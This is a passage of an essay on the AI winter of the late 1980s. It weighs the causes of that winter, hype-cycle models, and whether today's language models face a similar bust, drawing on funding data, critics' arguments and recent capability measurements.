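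Overselling explains why the disappointment was so great, but every computing boom involves some of it. The history of neural networks shows more clearly what was wrong with the technology itself. In 1986 the psychologist David Rumelhart and his colleagues Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a practical method for training networks with several layers. Bell Labs then applied such networks to handwritten digits, using examples from the US Postal Service, and by 1996 its software was in machines that read cheques. In language analysis, statistical methods had displaced hand-written grammar rules by around 1992.

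During the winter, programs that learned from examples improved while programs built from hand-written rules fell out of favour. Learning needed data and computing power, which became cheaper every year, whereas writing rules needed AI specialists, whom the boom had made scarce and expensive. But neural networks remained a minority interest until the 2010s, and their early commercial successes were as narrow as XCON. Even so, the progress of learning programs counts against the idea that customers and funders had turned against intelligent software in general.

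**Government money.** Phillips argues that DARPA's research spending alone had made up a large part of the AI market. The firms closest to MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon won the big early government contracts, and later found it harder to live on corporate customers alone. This explains well why the fall hurt particular firms so badly, but it explains less well how the winter began, because the dates don't fit. Lisp machine sales and conference attendance both peaked in 1986, more than a year before Schwartz arrived at DARPA, and Strategic Computing's budget did not peak until 1988.

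Public money abroad kept AI research going but did not create a market for its products. South Korea's government and universities put more money into AI, and its researchers published more. Japan kept up its spending on the Fifth Generation for over a decade and still found no buyers for the machines.

Academic founders made many of the management mistakes that Phillips describes, and some made others. Around 1987, when Lucid was renting its offices from IntelliCorp, Gabriel offered to adapt Lucid's Lisp to suit IntelliCorp's products for their shared customers. By his account, IntelliCorp's chief executive refused, saying that capitalism was based on non-cooperation.

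Better management did help individual firms. The Carnegie Group had never made a profit when it hired Dennis Yablonsky, an experienced software executive, as president in 1987. By 1992 it had been profitable for eight quarters and had 175 employees. But it did this mainly by writing custom software, so it had given up on the mass market that had attracted its investors. The database companies are a stronger test of how much management mattered, because they too grew out of research laboratories and had founders with more technical than commercial experience, and several of them thrived.

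The cost of acquiring and maintaining rules was probably the main cause, because it set expert systems apart from the technologies that succeeded around them. Overselling made the fall steeper. Government cuts and poor management mostly affected how soon firms failed and which ones survived. The hardware crossover was a separate event, and the one group of companies it ruined would have failed even if expert systems had been cheap to maintain.

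### Was Lisp to blame?

By the end of the 1980s Lisp had a bad reputation in business. Gabriel (1991), in *Lisp: Good News, Bad News, How to Win Big*, complained that this was largely unfair, because promoters of AI had raised expectations too high and then made scapegoats of the Lisp companies when expert systems disappointed. An October 1989 *Forbes* article headed "Where Lisp Slipped" added to the confusion. It was about the Lisp company Symbolics, and it described the language only as somewhat obscure and common in AI research.

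Gabriel's best evidence is on speed. In 1987 he compared Lisp with C, the standard language for Unix programs, on a Sun workstation. Lisp took 10 percent less time than C on the Tak test, 2 percent less on a test of data structures and 7 percent more on a program that splits text into words. The Lisp programs used 21 to 48 percent more memory. The tests were small and Gabriel sold Lisp for a living, but they are enough to show that a customer who gave up on Lisp after 1987 because they thought it was inherently slow was relying on outdated information.

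Most of the essay, though, is about Lisp's real faults:

- **Slow programs were easy to write.** One programmer had described some tables of numbers to the compiler incompletely. Correcting the description made the entire system 20 percent faster. C forced programmers to supply such details.
- **Programs were bulky.** A finished application normally carried the whole Lisp system with it, used or not. Lucid had to build a special tool to remove the unused parts, which helped cut one expert system, for aligning medical scanners, from 4.45 to 1.65 megabytes.
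- **Lisp mixed badly with other languages.** Gabriel called even the best facilities for this "simply a joke" next to the ease with which programs in C could be linked together.
- **Its lead in tools was shrinking.** Lisp's programming environments had hardly improved in ten years, and those for C were catching up.

Gabriel traced these faults to a design philosophy. Lisp's designers tried to do "the right thing", which meant building a complete and consistent system, however long it took. The designers of Unix and C cared most about keeping the software simple to implement, even when that left users to handle awkward cases. Gabriel called this second approach "worse is better". Simple software was easy to move to cheap computers, so it spread quickly, and once it had many users there was pressure to improve it. Gabriel predicted that by 1995 there would be a good operating system and programming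 language, and that "they will be Unix and C++". His explanation of Lisp's commercial troubles does not involve AI.

These faults probably contributed only a little to the winter. Phillips thinks that firms which began with standard languages did better, and names Neuron Data, which sold a shell for ordinary computers. But moving to C did not save Teknowledge. Lisp added to the cost of a product that was already too expensive for most customers. If the shells had been written in C from the start, a few more systems would probably have reached users, but the forecasts of a $12 billion market would still have been wrong.

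The AI winter hurt Lisp much more than Lisp's problems contributed to the winter. AI had provided most of the commercial demand for Lisp, and when the AI companies cut back or changed languages, the Lisp companies had few other customers. Lucid, for example, sold Lisp on the machines that had outcompeted Symbolics, but its market was still too small for it to grow. Gabriel said in the 2024 talk that the winter also nearly ended research on programming systems like the Lisp machines, in which the language, tools and operating system form a single live environment that programmers can change while it runs. When he looked for a research post in the late 1990s, he found that nobody wanted work in his areas.

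The Lisp machine market began to fall in 1987 because of chip prices. Customers were learning at the same time what expert systems cost to maintain, a problem caused by the difficulty of knowledge acquisition. The timing has made the two events look more closely connected than they were. They were linked because the same people had bought both products in the same few years, often buying the machine to run the software.

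### Lisp after the winter

Patrick Winston of MIT, whose AI textbook had been the most widely adopted of its generation, went on to write textbooks on C, C++, Java and Smalltalk. Senator cites them as evidence that these languages replaced Lisp in AI. But they are introductions to programming rather than AI, so they are better evidence of which languages students and employers wanted. Phillips, whose thesis Winston supervised, wrote in 1999 that MIT still taught both its introductory computer science course and its AI courses in a dialect of Lisp.

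Lisp did not recover when AI did, which suggests that the winter was not the only thing holding it back. A presentation at the European Lisp Symposium gave approximate counts of AI projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code: 335,000 in Python, 25,000 in C or C++, and about 250 in three dialects of Lisp combined. By the 2010s, programmers had spent two decades building libraries and training students in other languages, and neural networks depended more on fast arithmetic on large tables of numbers than on lists of symbols. Symbolic AI did not share fully in the recovery either. The AI Index (2018), an annual survey of the field, found that attendance at the two largest machine learning conferences had grown about fivefold and sevenfold since 2012, while conferences on symbolic reasoning had hardly grown.

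Much of what programmers had liked about Lisp survived in the languages that replaced it. Python recovers unused memory automatically, checks the types of values while a program runs, and lets a programmer define a function and try it at once. Lisp offered all three in the 1960s.

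## What a hype cycle is and whether AI has followed one

Commentators often treat the AI winter of the late 1980s as part of a hype cycle, a pattern in which expectations of a new technology rise to a peak, collapse and then recover to a modest plateau. The term comes from Gartner, an American consultancy that has published hype cycle charts since 1995. The fate of expert systems is much stronger evidence about the fate of language models if AI really moves in such cycles than if the cycle is only a convenient way to describe past events.

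Gartner's chart plots expectations against time and divides the curve into five stages. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025) describe them in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*:

1. **Innovation trigger.** A new idea attracts excitement before its practical uses are clear.
2. **Peak of inflated expectations.** Early successes and press coverage encourage many projects, most of which fail to deliver.
3. **Trough of disillusionment.** Interest and investment drop as the failures become known.
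4. **Slope of enlightenment.** Some users work out what the technology is good for.
5. **Plateau of productivity.** The technology becomes mainstream and brings steady benefits.

Gartner applies this curve to about 1,900 technologies a year on about 100 charts, according to *Opinion formation dynamics* (2018). Gartner tells clients on its website that the method shows how a technology "will evolve over time", so it offers the curve as a forecast as well as a description.

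### Bubbles, winters and setbacks

A financial bubble concerns prices. The economist Hyman Minsky (not the AI researcher Marvin Minsky) traced financial crises to the growth of lending in good times. Later writers usually summarise his account in five stages: displacement, boom, euphoria, profit-taking and panic. A new technology or policy creates a chance to profit, prices rise, and banks lend more. People then borrow to buy only because they expect prices to keep rising. Better-informed investors start to sell. In the panic, borrowers who cannot repay have to sell too, which pushes prices down and forces others to sell.

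A technology can keep spreading even when a bubble bursts, as the internet did after share prices fell in 2000. It can also disappoint its users without much of a bubble. The AI firms of the 1980s were funded mainly by venture capital, sales and government contracts, and there is little sign that forced selling by borrowers caused them to fail.

An AI winter is only the decline in a hype cycle, and the term does not imply that a recovery will follow. Ordinary progress with setbacks differs from both. Speech recognition is an example: DARPA's speech budget had a peak and a trough in the 1970s, but the technology had no such collapse.

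### The curve as two formulas

In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (2010), Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer of Stanford identified two older theories behind Gartner's curve. A bell-shaped curve represents expectations, which spread from person to person and then fade. An S-shaped curve represents the maturity of the technology, which improves slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all. Adding the two curves together gives the hype cycle. Steinert and Leifer strongly criticised Gartner's method and suggested that the company adopt a mathematical model to measure a technology's position on the curve.

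Campani and Vaglio (2014) proposed such a model in *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact*. They started from an equation for the growth of a population with limited food. Let *C* be the number of papers published so far on a subject, *k* the number there will ever be, and *r* the growth rate:

```
dC/dt = r · C · (k − C) / k
```

While papers are few, each one prompts others and growth is exponential. As *C* approaches *k*, the subject runs out and growth stops. The total follows an S-curve, so the number of new papers per year, which is the slope of that curve, follows a bell curve. Campani and Vaglio then assumed that technology draws on all the science done so far, so the number of patents per year is proportional to the value of *C* some time earlier.

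If the bell has a height of 1, the model becomes:

```
expectations(t) = 4e^(−r(t − m)) / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))²
maturity(t)     = q / (1 + e^(−r(t − m − d)))
hype(t)         = expectations(t) + maturity(t)
```

Here *m* is the year in which expectations peak, *d* is the delay before the technology follows, and *q* is the height of the plateau. The table shows the value of hype for *r* = 1, *m* = 4, *q* = 0.5 and two values of *d*. The last column leaves out the maturity curve.

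| Year | Delay of six years | Delay of one year | Technology never matures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| 12 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 14 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The six-year delay produces Gartner's curve, with a peak in year 4, a trough in year 8 and a plateau at 0.5. With a one-year delay, hype declines to the plateau without a trough. If the technology never matures, there is no plateau either.

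A trough forms when the total drops below the S-curve's plateau. Let *x* be the number of years since the peak, and keep *r* = 1. When *x* is large, the bell adds about 4e^(−x) to the total, while the S-curve falls short of its plateau by about *q*·e^(*d*)·e^(−x). The total is therefore below the plateau only if the delay *d* exceeds ln(4/*q*), which is about 2.1 years for *q* = 0.5. If interest grew at a rate of 0.3 instead of 1, the delay would have to be nearly seven years.

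The peak, trough and plateau follow from the curves and numbers that the modeller picks. Hype peaks because the model uses a bell curve, and it levels off because the model uses an S-curve. The modeller also chooses the plateau's height. Campani and Vaglio followed Gartner's approach and set it at half the height of the peak, but acknowledged that papers and patents are different things whose heights cannot be compared directly.

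Their own main test did not produce the hype cycle's trough, because the delay between research and patents was too short. They counted more than 8,000 papers and about 20,000 patents on organic light-emitting diodes, which are used in many phone screens. Research took off in 1990 and patents in 1995. Papers followed a bell curve and patents levelled off, which supports the two separate curves.

### How often technologies follow it

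Steinert and Leifer went through Gartner's reports on energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. They checked Gartner's charts for three of these (tidal power, solar panels and a method of burning gasified coal) against counts of news articles and internet searches, and based much of their criticism on the results. Steinert later repeated the exercise with Gartner's own technology databases. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) reported "incongruences" in Gartner's reports. It suggested that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within ordinary models of a technology's life, without assuming that every technology goes through all three.

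Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, reviewed two decades of hype cycle charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). His firm, Icon Ventures, said the predictions had held up "not that well". According to *Worth Reading* (2020), a blog post about the review, Mullany found that many technologies simply die, and that nobody noticed some major ones even as they became mainstream.

None of this gives a reliable figure for the share of technologies that complete the curve, and Gartner's charts are a poor source for one because Gartner chooses the technologies and decides where each belongs. The charts may also influence what they describe. Steinert and Leifer found that they had a strong effect on large companies' investment decisions, and a manager who reads that a technology is about to enter the trough has a reason to stop buying it.

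To be testable, the model would have to rule something out, for example by holding that a technology has one peak, then one trough, then a plateau lower than the peak. In practice, supporters can explain away almost any exception. They can say that a technology that never recovers became obsolete before reaching the plateau, that one that skips the trough, as text messaging did, was unusually fast, and that one that collapses twice has started a new cycle.

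### Expert systems and neural networks

Expert systems fit the strict version of the hype cycle fairly well. MYCIN and XCON were the trigger, the market forecasts of 1986 mark the peak, and the trough began soon afterwards. The survival of expert systems' rules as "business logic" looks like a plateau, but there was no recovery if we count only products sold as expert systems.

The order of events also fits the hype cycle poorly, because in the late 1980s satisfied users were already on the slope of enlightenment while suppliers were falling into the trough of disillusionment. Lisp machines are a simpler case. Their sales rose, fell and never recovered, as in the last column of the table.

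Neural networks do not fit the strict version of the hype cycle, because a single bell curve added to a single S-curve cannot produce their repeated rises and falls. Rosenblatt's perceptron attracted great interest around 1960, but the approach then lost most of its support. It revived after 1986, stayed a minority interest through the 1990s and 2000s, and rose again in the 2010s to a level far above either earlier peak.

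Pitkäranta and Hyvönen describe AI as a changing collection of techniques, each with its own hype cycle, so the field's history is many overlapping cycles. This is more accurate than a single wave, but it makes the model even harder to test, because enough overlapping curves can be made to fit any history. It also requires keeping the techniques distinct. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen attribute the 1970s winter to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 criticism of the perceptron, but DARPA's cuts in the 1970s fell on robots and speech recognition, which had little to do with the perceptron.

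Their other example is software agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In 1996 the computer scientist Hyacinth Nwana warned that any information-based business that did not invest in agents "may be committing commercial hara-kiri". Three years later, Nwana and a colleague wrote that expectations had been too high. In December 2024 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's head, predicted that AI agents would take over the logic of business applications. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen point out that the earlier disappointment does not prove anything about the new agents, since the underlying technology has changed so much.

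### The Semantic Web

The Semantic Web is a useful test because it was a boom in symbolic AI during a supposed winter. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and colleagues described the idea in 2001. Websites would publish facts in a standard notation that programs could read. A clinic's site might state that a person is a physiotherapist, works on Tuesdays and accepts a particular insurance plan. A software agent could combine such facts from many sites, reason about them and book an appointment. Research grew rapidly between 2000 and 2010 and then attracted less attention, though some of its standards and methods are still used in large databases of linked facts.

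Pitkäranta and Hyvönen collected 16 published drawings of the summers and winters in AI's history and converted them to a common scale from −10 to +10. The drawings typically showed 1995 to 2010 as a winter, and none of them mentioned the Semantic Web or software agents. One reason may be how computer scientists classify the subject. The Semantic Web consists of logic, rules and knowledge representation, the central topics of symbolic AI, but the ACM's official scheme puts it under information systems.

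The exercise is better evidence about how people draw AI's history than about the history itself. The scale gives every drawing a high of +10 and a low of −10, regardless of the size of the changes it shows, and later illustrators may have copied earlier ones. But the exercise shows that the shape of AI's cycles depends on which subjects an author counts as AI. For example, adding the Semantic Web would make the years after 2000 look much warmer.

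The Semantic Web also shared the knowledge acquisition bottleneck of expert systems. Somebody had to write and maintain machine-readable descriptions for millions of websites, and the sites' owners had little reason to do it until useful agents existed.

### Promises and threats

Colin Garvey, then a doctoral student who studied science and technology, explained the cycles without using a curve. His *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018) treats AI's history as a series of promises that brought in money and then had to be kept. People who break too many promises are no longer believed when they make new ones.

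Garvey's first example is a 1958 paper in which Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected that such statements were "magnificent" but "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell replied that they had a duty to alert leading thinkers to developments only a decade away. When such machines did not arrive, Garvey writes, ARPA cut its funding and AI's promises lost their value.

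According to Garvey, Feigenbaum then turned to competition with Japan, because sponsors who no longer believed that American researchers could build intelligent machines might still fear that Japan would. Feigenbaum praised the Fifth Generation project as a keynote speaker in Tokyo in 1981, then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it. In 1983, Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written ELIZA, noticed that the ambitions attributed to Japan were nearly the same as those Simon and Newell had described 25 years earlier.

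Garvey's account explains why researchers kept exaggerating after earlier exaggerations had hurt them, which the hype cycle does not. Their sponsors could not easily check the claims, and a modest proposal had to compete with bold ones. The account is weaker on particular causes. Garvey credits Simon and Newell's predictions with persuading ARPA to fund AI, but the large grants came only with Licklider, after 1962. Kahn had also set out to rebuild DARPA's computing budget before Japan announced its project.

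Garvey's choice of low point is also odd: the 1996 match in which Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, beat IBM's computer Deep Blue 4–2. Deep Blue won a game against the champion, which is strong evidence of progress, and it won the rematch the following year, fulfilling Simon and Newell's prediction about 30 years late.

A broader objection from historians is that stories of this kind generalize from insiders' experience. Garvey notes that AI insiders wrote most of the field's histories, usually from a narrowly American point of view. Yet the essay relies heavily on insiders' memories of the 1970s, including Moravec's and Feigenbaum's. Haigh's membership figures for that decade show steady growth outside the laboratories those men knew. A cycle of promise and punishment may describe a few elite groups and their sponsor quite accurately and still be wrong about the field as a whole.

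### Fifteen narratives and 914 companies

If AI is a collection of techniques, money may move between them without leaving the field. This is the main argument of *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (roughly, "We studied 914 AI companies and came to see bubbles differently"), a commentary by the Chinese media account Beating. The Chinese business site Huxiu published it on 3 December 2026.

Beating's team divided 70 years of AI into at least 15 "narratives", each a story about one technology that attracted investors. They include expert systems, Lisp machines, speech recognition, computer vision, self-driving cars and today's large models. The team's database has 1,742 funding rounds and valuations, the histories of 246 listed companies and 239 public promises with a target year.

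The best-known result is that companies, researchers and governments kept only about 10 percent of these promises on time. Of the 124 promises behind that figure, they kept 13 on time, 5 late and 17 partly, and did not keep 89. The late ones took between 1.8 and 3.7 times as long as promised. The other 115 of the 239 promises presumably have target dates that have not yet passed.

The sample leans heavily towards Elon Musk, who made 78 of the 239 promises, mostly about self-driving cars and robots, and towards self-driving, which accounts for 95 of the total. It includes only public statements with a date attached, which are usually the boldest ones. The figure is good evidence that executives who announce dates for driverless cars are nearly always too optimistic, but weak evidence about AI forecasts in general.

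The findings on funding are more useful. The team added up funding by narrative and year, and in 14 of the 84 cases where it could compare one year with the year before, funding fell by more than half. Investment in computer vision companies fell by 67 percent in the two years after its 2020 peak, and investment in software for automating office work fell by 86 percent after 2021. By the AI Index's count, private investment in AI as a whole fell by only 28 percent between 2021 and 2023, and by 2025 it was 2.4 times its 2021 level.

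The later part of the hype cycle can fit badly, as it does for self-driving cars. In 2025 dollars, their funding fell from $11.1 billion in 2021 to a trough of $1.7 billion in 2023, then reached $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, well above the supposed peak. Investors had also become choosier. Waymo, Google's sister company, took 68 percent of the money in the second wave, while the leading company in the first wave took 23 percent.

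Gartner's charts have a similar problem. In August 2024, Gartner (2024) announced that generative AI, which produces text and images, was past the peak of inflated expectations. By Beating's count, the companies building the most advanced models raised $29.9 billion that year and nearly ten times as much in the first eleven months of 2026. Gartner can reply that its curve measures expectations, not investment, and in October 2026 Gartner (2026) still described the value companies got from AI as uneven. But investors are unlikely to have lowered their expectations of a technology while putting nearly ten times as much money into it.

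The claim that capital moves between AI narratives and rarely leaves AI is plausible for recent years, but the evidence for it has gaps. Falling totals in one narrative and rising totals in another do not show that the same investors moved. By Beating's own account, much of the new money came from sovereign wealth funds, cloud companies and chip makers. The AI Index series begins in 2013, so it doesn't cover the 1990s and 2000s. The results also depend on how the team sorted companies into narratives, since a company that changes its description from "computer vision" to "robotics" shifts the totals even if no investor has moved money.

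People also moved between narratives. Of the founders of Chinese companies that build large language models, 22 percent came from companies in the previous wave, most often in computer vision. Among robotics founders, 29 percent did, most often from self-driving companies. Investors in Lisp machines were left with less. Symbolics's remaining assets sold for about $535,000 in 1995, and its shareholders received nothing.

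Beating's team counts only one true AI winter, the one that began in the late 1980s, when attendance at the AAAI conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993. Money and people left the field together that time. One likely reason is that investors who lost faith in hand-written rules had no other large AI market to move to, since expert systems and Lisp machines shared the same customers and the companies selling neural networks were tiny.

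## The argument that language models will end in a winter

Many critics of the present boom argue that AI will collapse again because it has collapsed before. *A timeline of artificial intelligence (AI), 1940s to today* (2024), a popular version of this argument from the Genetic Literacy Project, compares current claims with a 1958 newspaper story reporting that the US Navy expected the perceptron to lead to machines that could "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because machines that use neural networks now do the first four.

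Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The boom of the 1980s promised what its technology could not do.
2. The boom in language models is like it in the respects that matter.
3. Booms of that kind end in winters.
4. So a winter is coming for language models.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it has no date, so a winter in 2027 or in 2045 would seem to confirm it.

The first premise is mostly right. The market forecasts of 1986 were at least five times too high, and DARPA paid for a general expert system that it never got. But Lisp machines did what their makers said they would, and lost to cheaper computers that could do the same work. XCON and other expert systems with one narrow job also did much of what was promised. Companies failed when they tried to repeat these successes on other problems, because each new problem needed its own rules and scarce specialists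 to write and maintain them.

The most important similarity between language models and symbolic AI is therefore the cost of applying them to new problems and keeping them correct. Hype is a weaker similarity, because relational databases were also hyped and succeeded.

### Senator's comparison

Senator makes the most detailed case that the two booms are alike. In each, a single technique dominated both research and applications, researchers and investors were excited, and the work needed special hardware. Senator also recalls that AI scientists in the mid-1980s wrote as if they were so scarce that they could choose among sponsors. This attitude may have helped them in the short term, but it probably discouraged later sponsors.

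Senator's most useful idea is that a language model is another way of capturing knowledge. In the 1980s people wrote knowledge down as rules. In the 1990s and 2000s programs learned it from data sets, and language models now learn it from text on the internet. This gives them far more knowledge than any expert system had, but nobody has checked all of it, and people can hardly inspect the huge number of weights that store it.

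To measure the boom in research, Senator counted the papers at AAAI's main conference with "large language model" or "LLM" in their titles:

| Conference | Papers |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 |
| 2023 | 2 |
| 2024 | 72 |
| 2025 | 264 |

Eight titles at the first AAAI conference in 1980 contained "expert" or "expert system", and nine did in 1982. At the Innovative Applications conference, language models first appeared in the titles of deployed applications in 2025, when four of the nine titles included them.

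These counts are evidence of how quickly researchers changed subject. They do not show that language models take up a larger share of research than expert systems did, because Senator gives no totals for the AAAI conferences, which have grown enormously. They also are not evidence of whether the technology will disappoint, although if it did, many researchers would have to find something else to work on.

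### The 95 percent figure

Senator also cites the AI Index's finding that 78 percent of organisations use AI for at least one function, but contrasts it with a claim from NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab, that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots are failing. The 95 percent figure has become standard evidence that a winter is near, but it is much weaker than it sounds.

The figure comes from a 2025 report, *The GenAI Divide*. According to Virtualization Review (2025), the researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects between January and June of that year, held 52 interviews with representatives of organisations, and collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences. Fortune (2025), which did much to spread the figure, described the research as 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees.

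Fortune's article also explained that about 5 percent of pilots had achieved rapid revenue growth, and most of the rest had little or no measurable effect on profit and loss. By this standard, a pilot that saved staff an hour a day could count as a failure if the saving did not show in the accounts.

The 5 percent in *The GenAI Divide* is a share of organisations. Some 60 percent had looked into custom or specialised AI systems, 20 percent had run a pilot and 5 percent had put a system into production. By those numbers, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot reached production. Nearly 40 percent of organisations reported deploying general chatbots.

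The sample is also a problem, because people who attend conferences and agree to answer questions are not typical of business. The researchers made companies anonymous, so outsiders cannot check individual cases. Fortune (2025) pointed out in a second article that NANDA develops ways for AI agents to work together and might benefit if people thought current methods were failing. Fortune saw no sign that the project had skewed its results.

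The NANDA study attributes the failures mainly to tools that did not adapt to a company's work. This is a real warning, because an inability to learn from use was also one of the main complaints about expert systems. But the study describes the first half of 2025, and the models have changed a great deal since. It also isn't comparable to Gill's finding that only about a third of early expert systems were still thriving by 1992, because Gill traced commercial applications over five years, while many of the projects NANDA looked at were still in trials.

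### AI as a brand

The linguist Emily Bender thinks the problem starts with the name "artificial intelligence". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the term a marketing device from its first use in 1955, when McCarthy and his colleagues needed a label that would cover several unrelated problems and appeal to a sponsor. The term now covers protein folding, chess, translation and chatbots, which suggests that one flexible machine does all these things, when they are separate systems. On this account, winters come when researchers promise too much and funders become disillusioned.

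Thomas Haigh (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, observes that the computer industry usually gives old ideas new names, but in the 2020s it gave a new technology an old one. He argues that neural network researchers took back the discredited term "artificial intelligence" because the public knew it from science fiction. A warning that "large language models will kill us all" would lead people to ask how, whereas everyone has seen a film about murderous artificial intelligence.

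Both are persuasive about publicity. Bender's objection to the idea of one flexible machine works well against grouping a protein-folding program with a chatbot, but less well against language models, since the same model can translate, write code and solve mathematical problems. Bender warns that researchers have wrongly treated large data sets and collections of test tasks as proof of generality. That is a fair criticism of the tests, but a user who gets both a translation and a working program from one model can see without a test that it does both.

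Bender also notes that research on practical problems continues during winters, often without the AI label. If so, a winter could discredit the label while language models stay in daily use, as rule-based programs did under the name "business logic".

Although Haigh is a harsh critic of chatbots, his column gives little support to the second premise. In a table comparing the two eras, he notes that both had plenty of hype, needed the fastest computers and applied the name "AI" to an arbitrary collection of technologies. But the older AI was mostly academic, funded by government and rarely used outside the laboratory, while the new AI is mostly commercial, funded by investors and run on the big technology companies' platforms. He also writes that in the 2010s, after decades of disappointment, neural networks began to exceed expectations in one application after another.

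### Do the models only look capable?

Haigh's strongest evidence against chatbots is a set of tests with the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show. A contestant chooses one of three doors, knowing that one hides a car and the others hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a switch to the remaining door. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from one in three to two in three.

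ChatGPT correctly explained why switching doors helps in the Monty Hall problem. Haigh then made six versions in which switching would not help, changing a word or two in each. In one, the host opened a door and revealed the car. In another, both unopened doors hid cars. ChatGPT recommended switching every time and gave fluent but contradictory reasons. Haigh concluded that it was imitating explanations in its training text rather than reasoning about the doors.

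Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, had described the general fault in 2021 in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. Neural networks are prone to "shortcut learning", in which a system picks up patterns in its training examples that lead to the right answer for the wrong reason. It then fails on cases where the pattern no longer holds, much as SHRDLU and MYCIN failed outside the cases they were built for. Mitchell also listed four mistaken assumptions behind overconfident forecasts:

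- **Progress on a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence.** The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart compared it to thinking that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon.
- **What is easy for people is easy for machines.** Mathematics and board games have proved easier to automate than walking down a crowded street.
- **Words like "learn" and "understand" mean the same for machines as for people.** Researchers also name tests after skills, such as reading comprehension, that the tests barely measure.
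- **Intelligence is all in the brain.** Mitchell thinks that human reasoning may depend on bodies, emotions and social life.

Mitchell expected the cycle of springs and winters to continue. As historical support, the essay quotes Drew McDermott's worst case from 1984, in which Strategic Computing, a single programme, would collapse. Mitchell's version replaces the programme's name with "[funding]", so the warning seems to be about money for the whole field. The essay also presents McDermott as describing a cycle, although he was describing one possible disaster that he thought unlikely.

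Haigh's and Mitchell's examples were fair when they chose them but are now old. Haigh tested a chatbot from 2024. In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) called its abilities "jagged", meaning that they exceed those of human experts in some areas and fall well short in others. But the gaps were no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts, so they were harder to describe.

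### Advice for avoiding a winter

Some critics think a winter is avoidable and want to prevent it. In *A brief history of AI*, Amirhosein Toosi and colleagues advise researchers to take philosophical criticism seriously, stop exaggerating, define AI clearly, do more careful research, expect people to stop calling a method "AI" once they understand it, make systems easier to explain, and reduce bias. As evidence of careless research, they cite a review of more than 400 studies that used machine learning to detect Covid-19 in chest scans. The review found none fit for use in hospitals.

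The advice on exaggeration fits the history best and the advice on explanation worst. Anyone could read XCON's rules, and an expert system could show the chain of rules behind its answer, but customers still gave up on many of these systems. Better explanations might make hospitals more willing to use AI, but a lack of them did not cause the winter of the late 1980s.

### What learning from data changed

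Three problems ruined the economics of expert systems: knowledge acquisition, upkeep and brittleness. Language models have changed all three, though not equally.

The greatest difference between the two booms is in how systems acquire knowledge, because the difficulty of acquiring it was probably the main cause of the earlier bust. Expert system shells came without domain knowledge, whereas a language model comes with broad general knowledge that its developer has paid for once and can sell to millions of customers. That knowledge includes much of the common sense that Cyc's staff spent decades writing by hand.

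People still do some of the work. A model cannot learn from the internet what a company's staff know but have never written down, and XCON's builders faced the same difficulty. People also write examples for models to learn from, judge their answers and design tests. *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* (Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues, 2026) argues that as systems learn more, the human contribution does not shrink but moves, "mostly to places our instruments do not record". If this is right, comparing how many people wrote rules then with how many do now underestimates how much human work AI still needs.

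Upkeep has moved from the customer to the developer. Digital's staff altered about 60 of XCON's rules a week. A company that uses a language model can give it current documents to consult and wait for the developer to release a better model. But errors are harder to correct at the source than they were in XCON, where an engineer could find the faulty rule and rewrite it. No single weight in a language model holds a fact that an engineer could replace. Each new model may also behave differently on tasks that worked before, so careful customers have to repeat their tests.

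**Brittleness** takes a different form in language models. A model asked about the car with the stuck fuel gauge would probably suggest checking the gauge, since many repair guides do. Expert systems failed just outside a small, known area. Language models fail less often, but they have no such clear boundary, so a user may not be able to predict where they will fail. They also share the worst fault of expert systems, giving wrong answers without warning.

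### The record of 2026

Language models would disappoint as expert systems did only if their abilities stalled well short of what their makers promised. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks these abilities with the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

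These hours are less exact than they look, because METR has to estimate how long people take. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in those estimates as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. But the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. METR may still have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could distort the trend.

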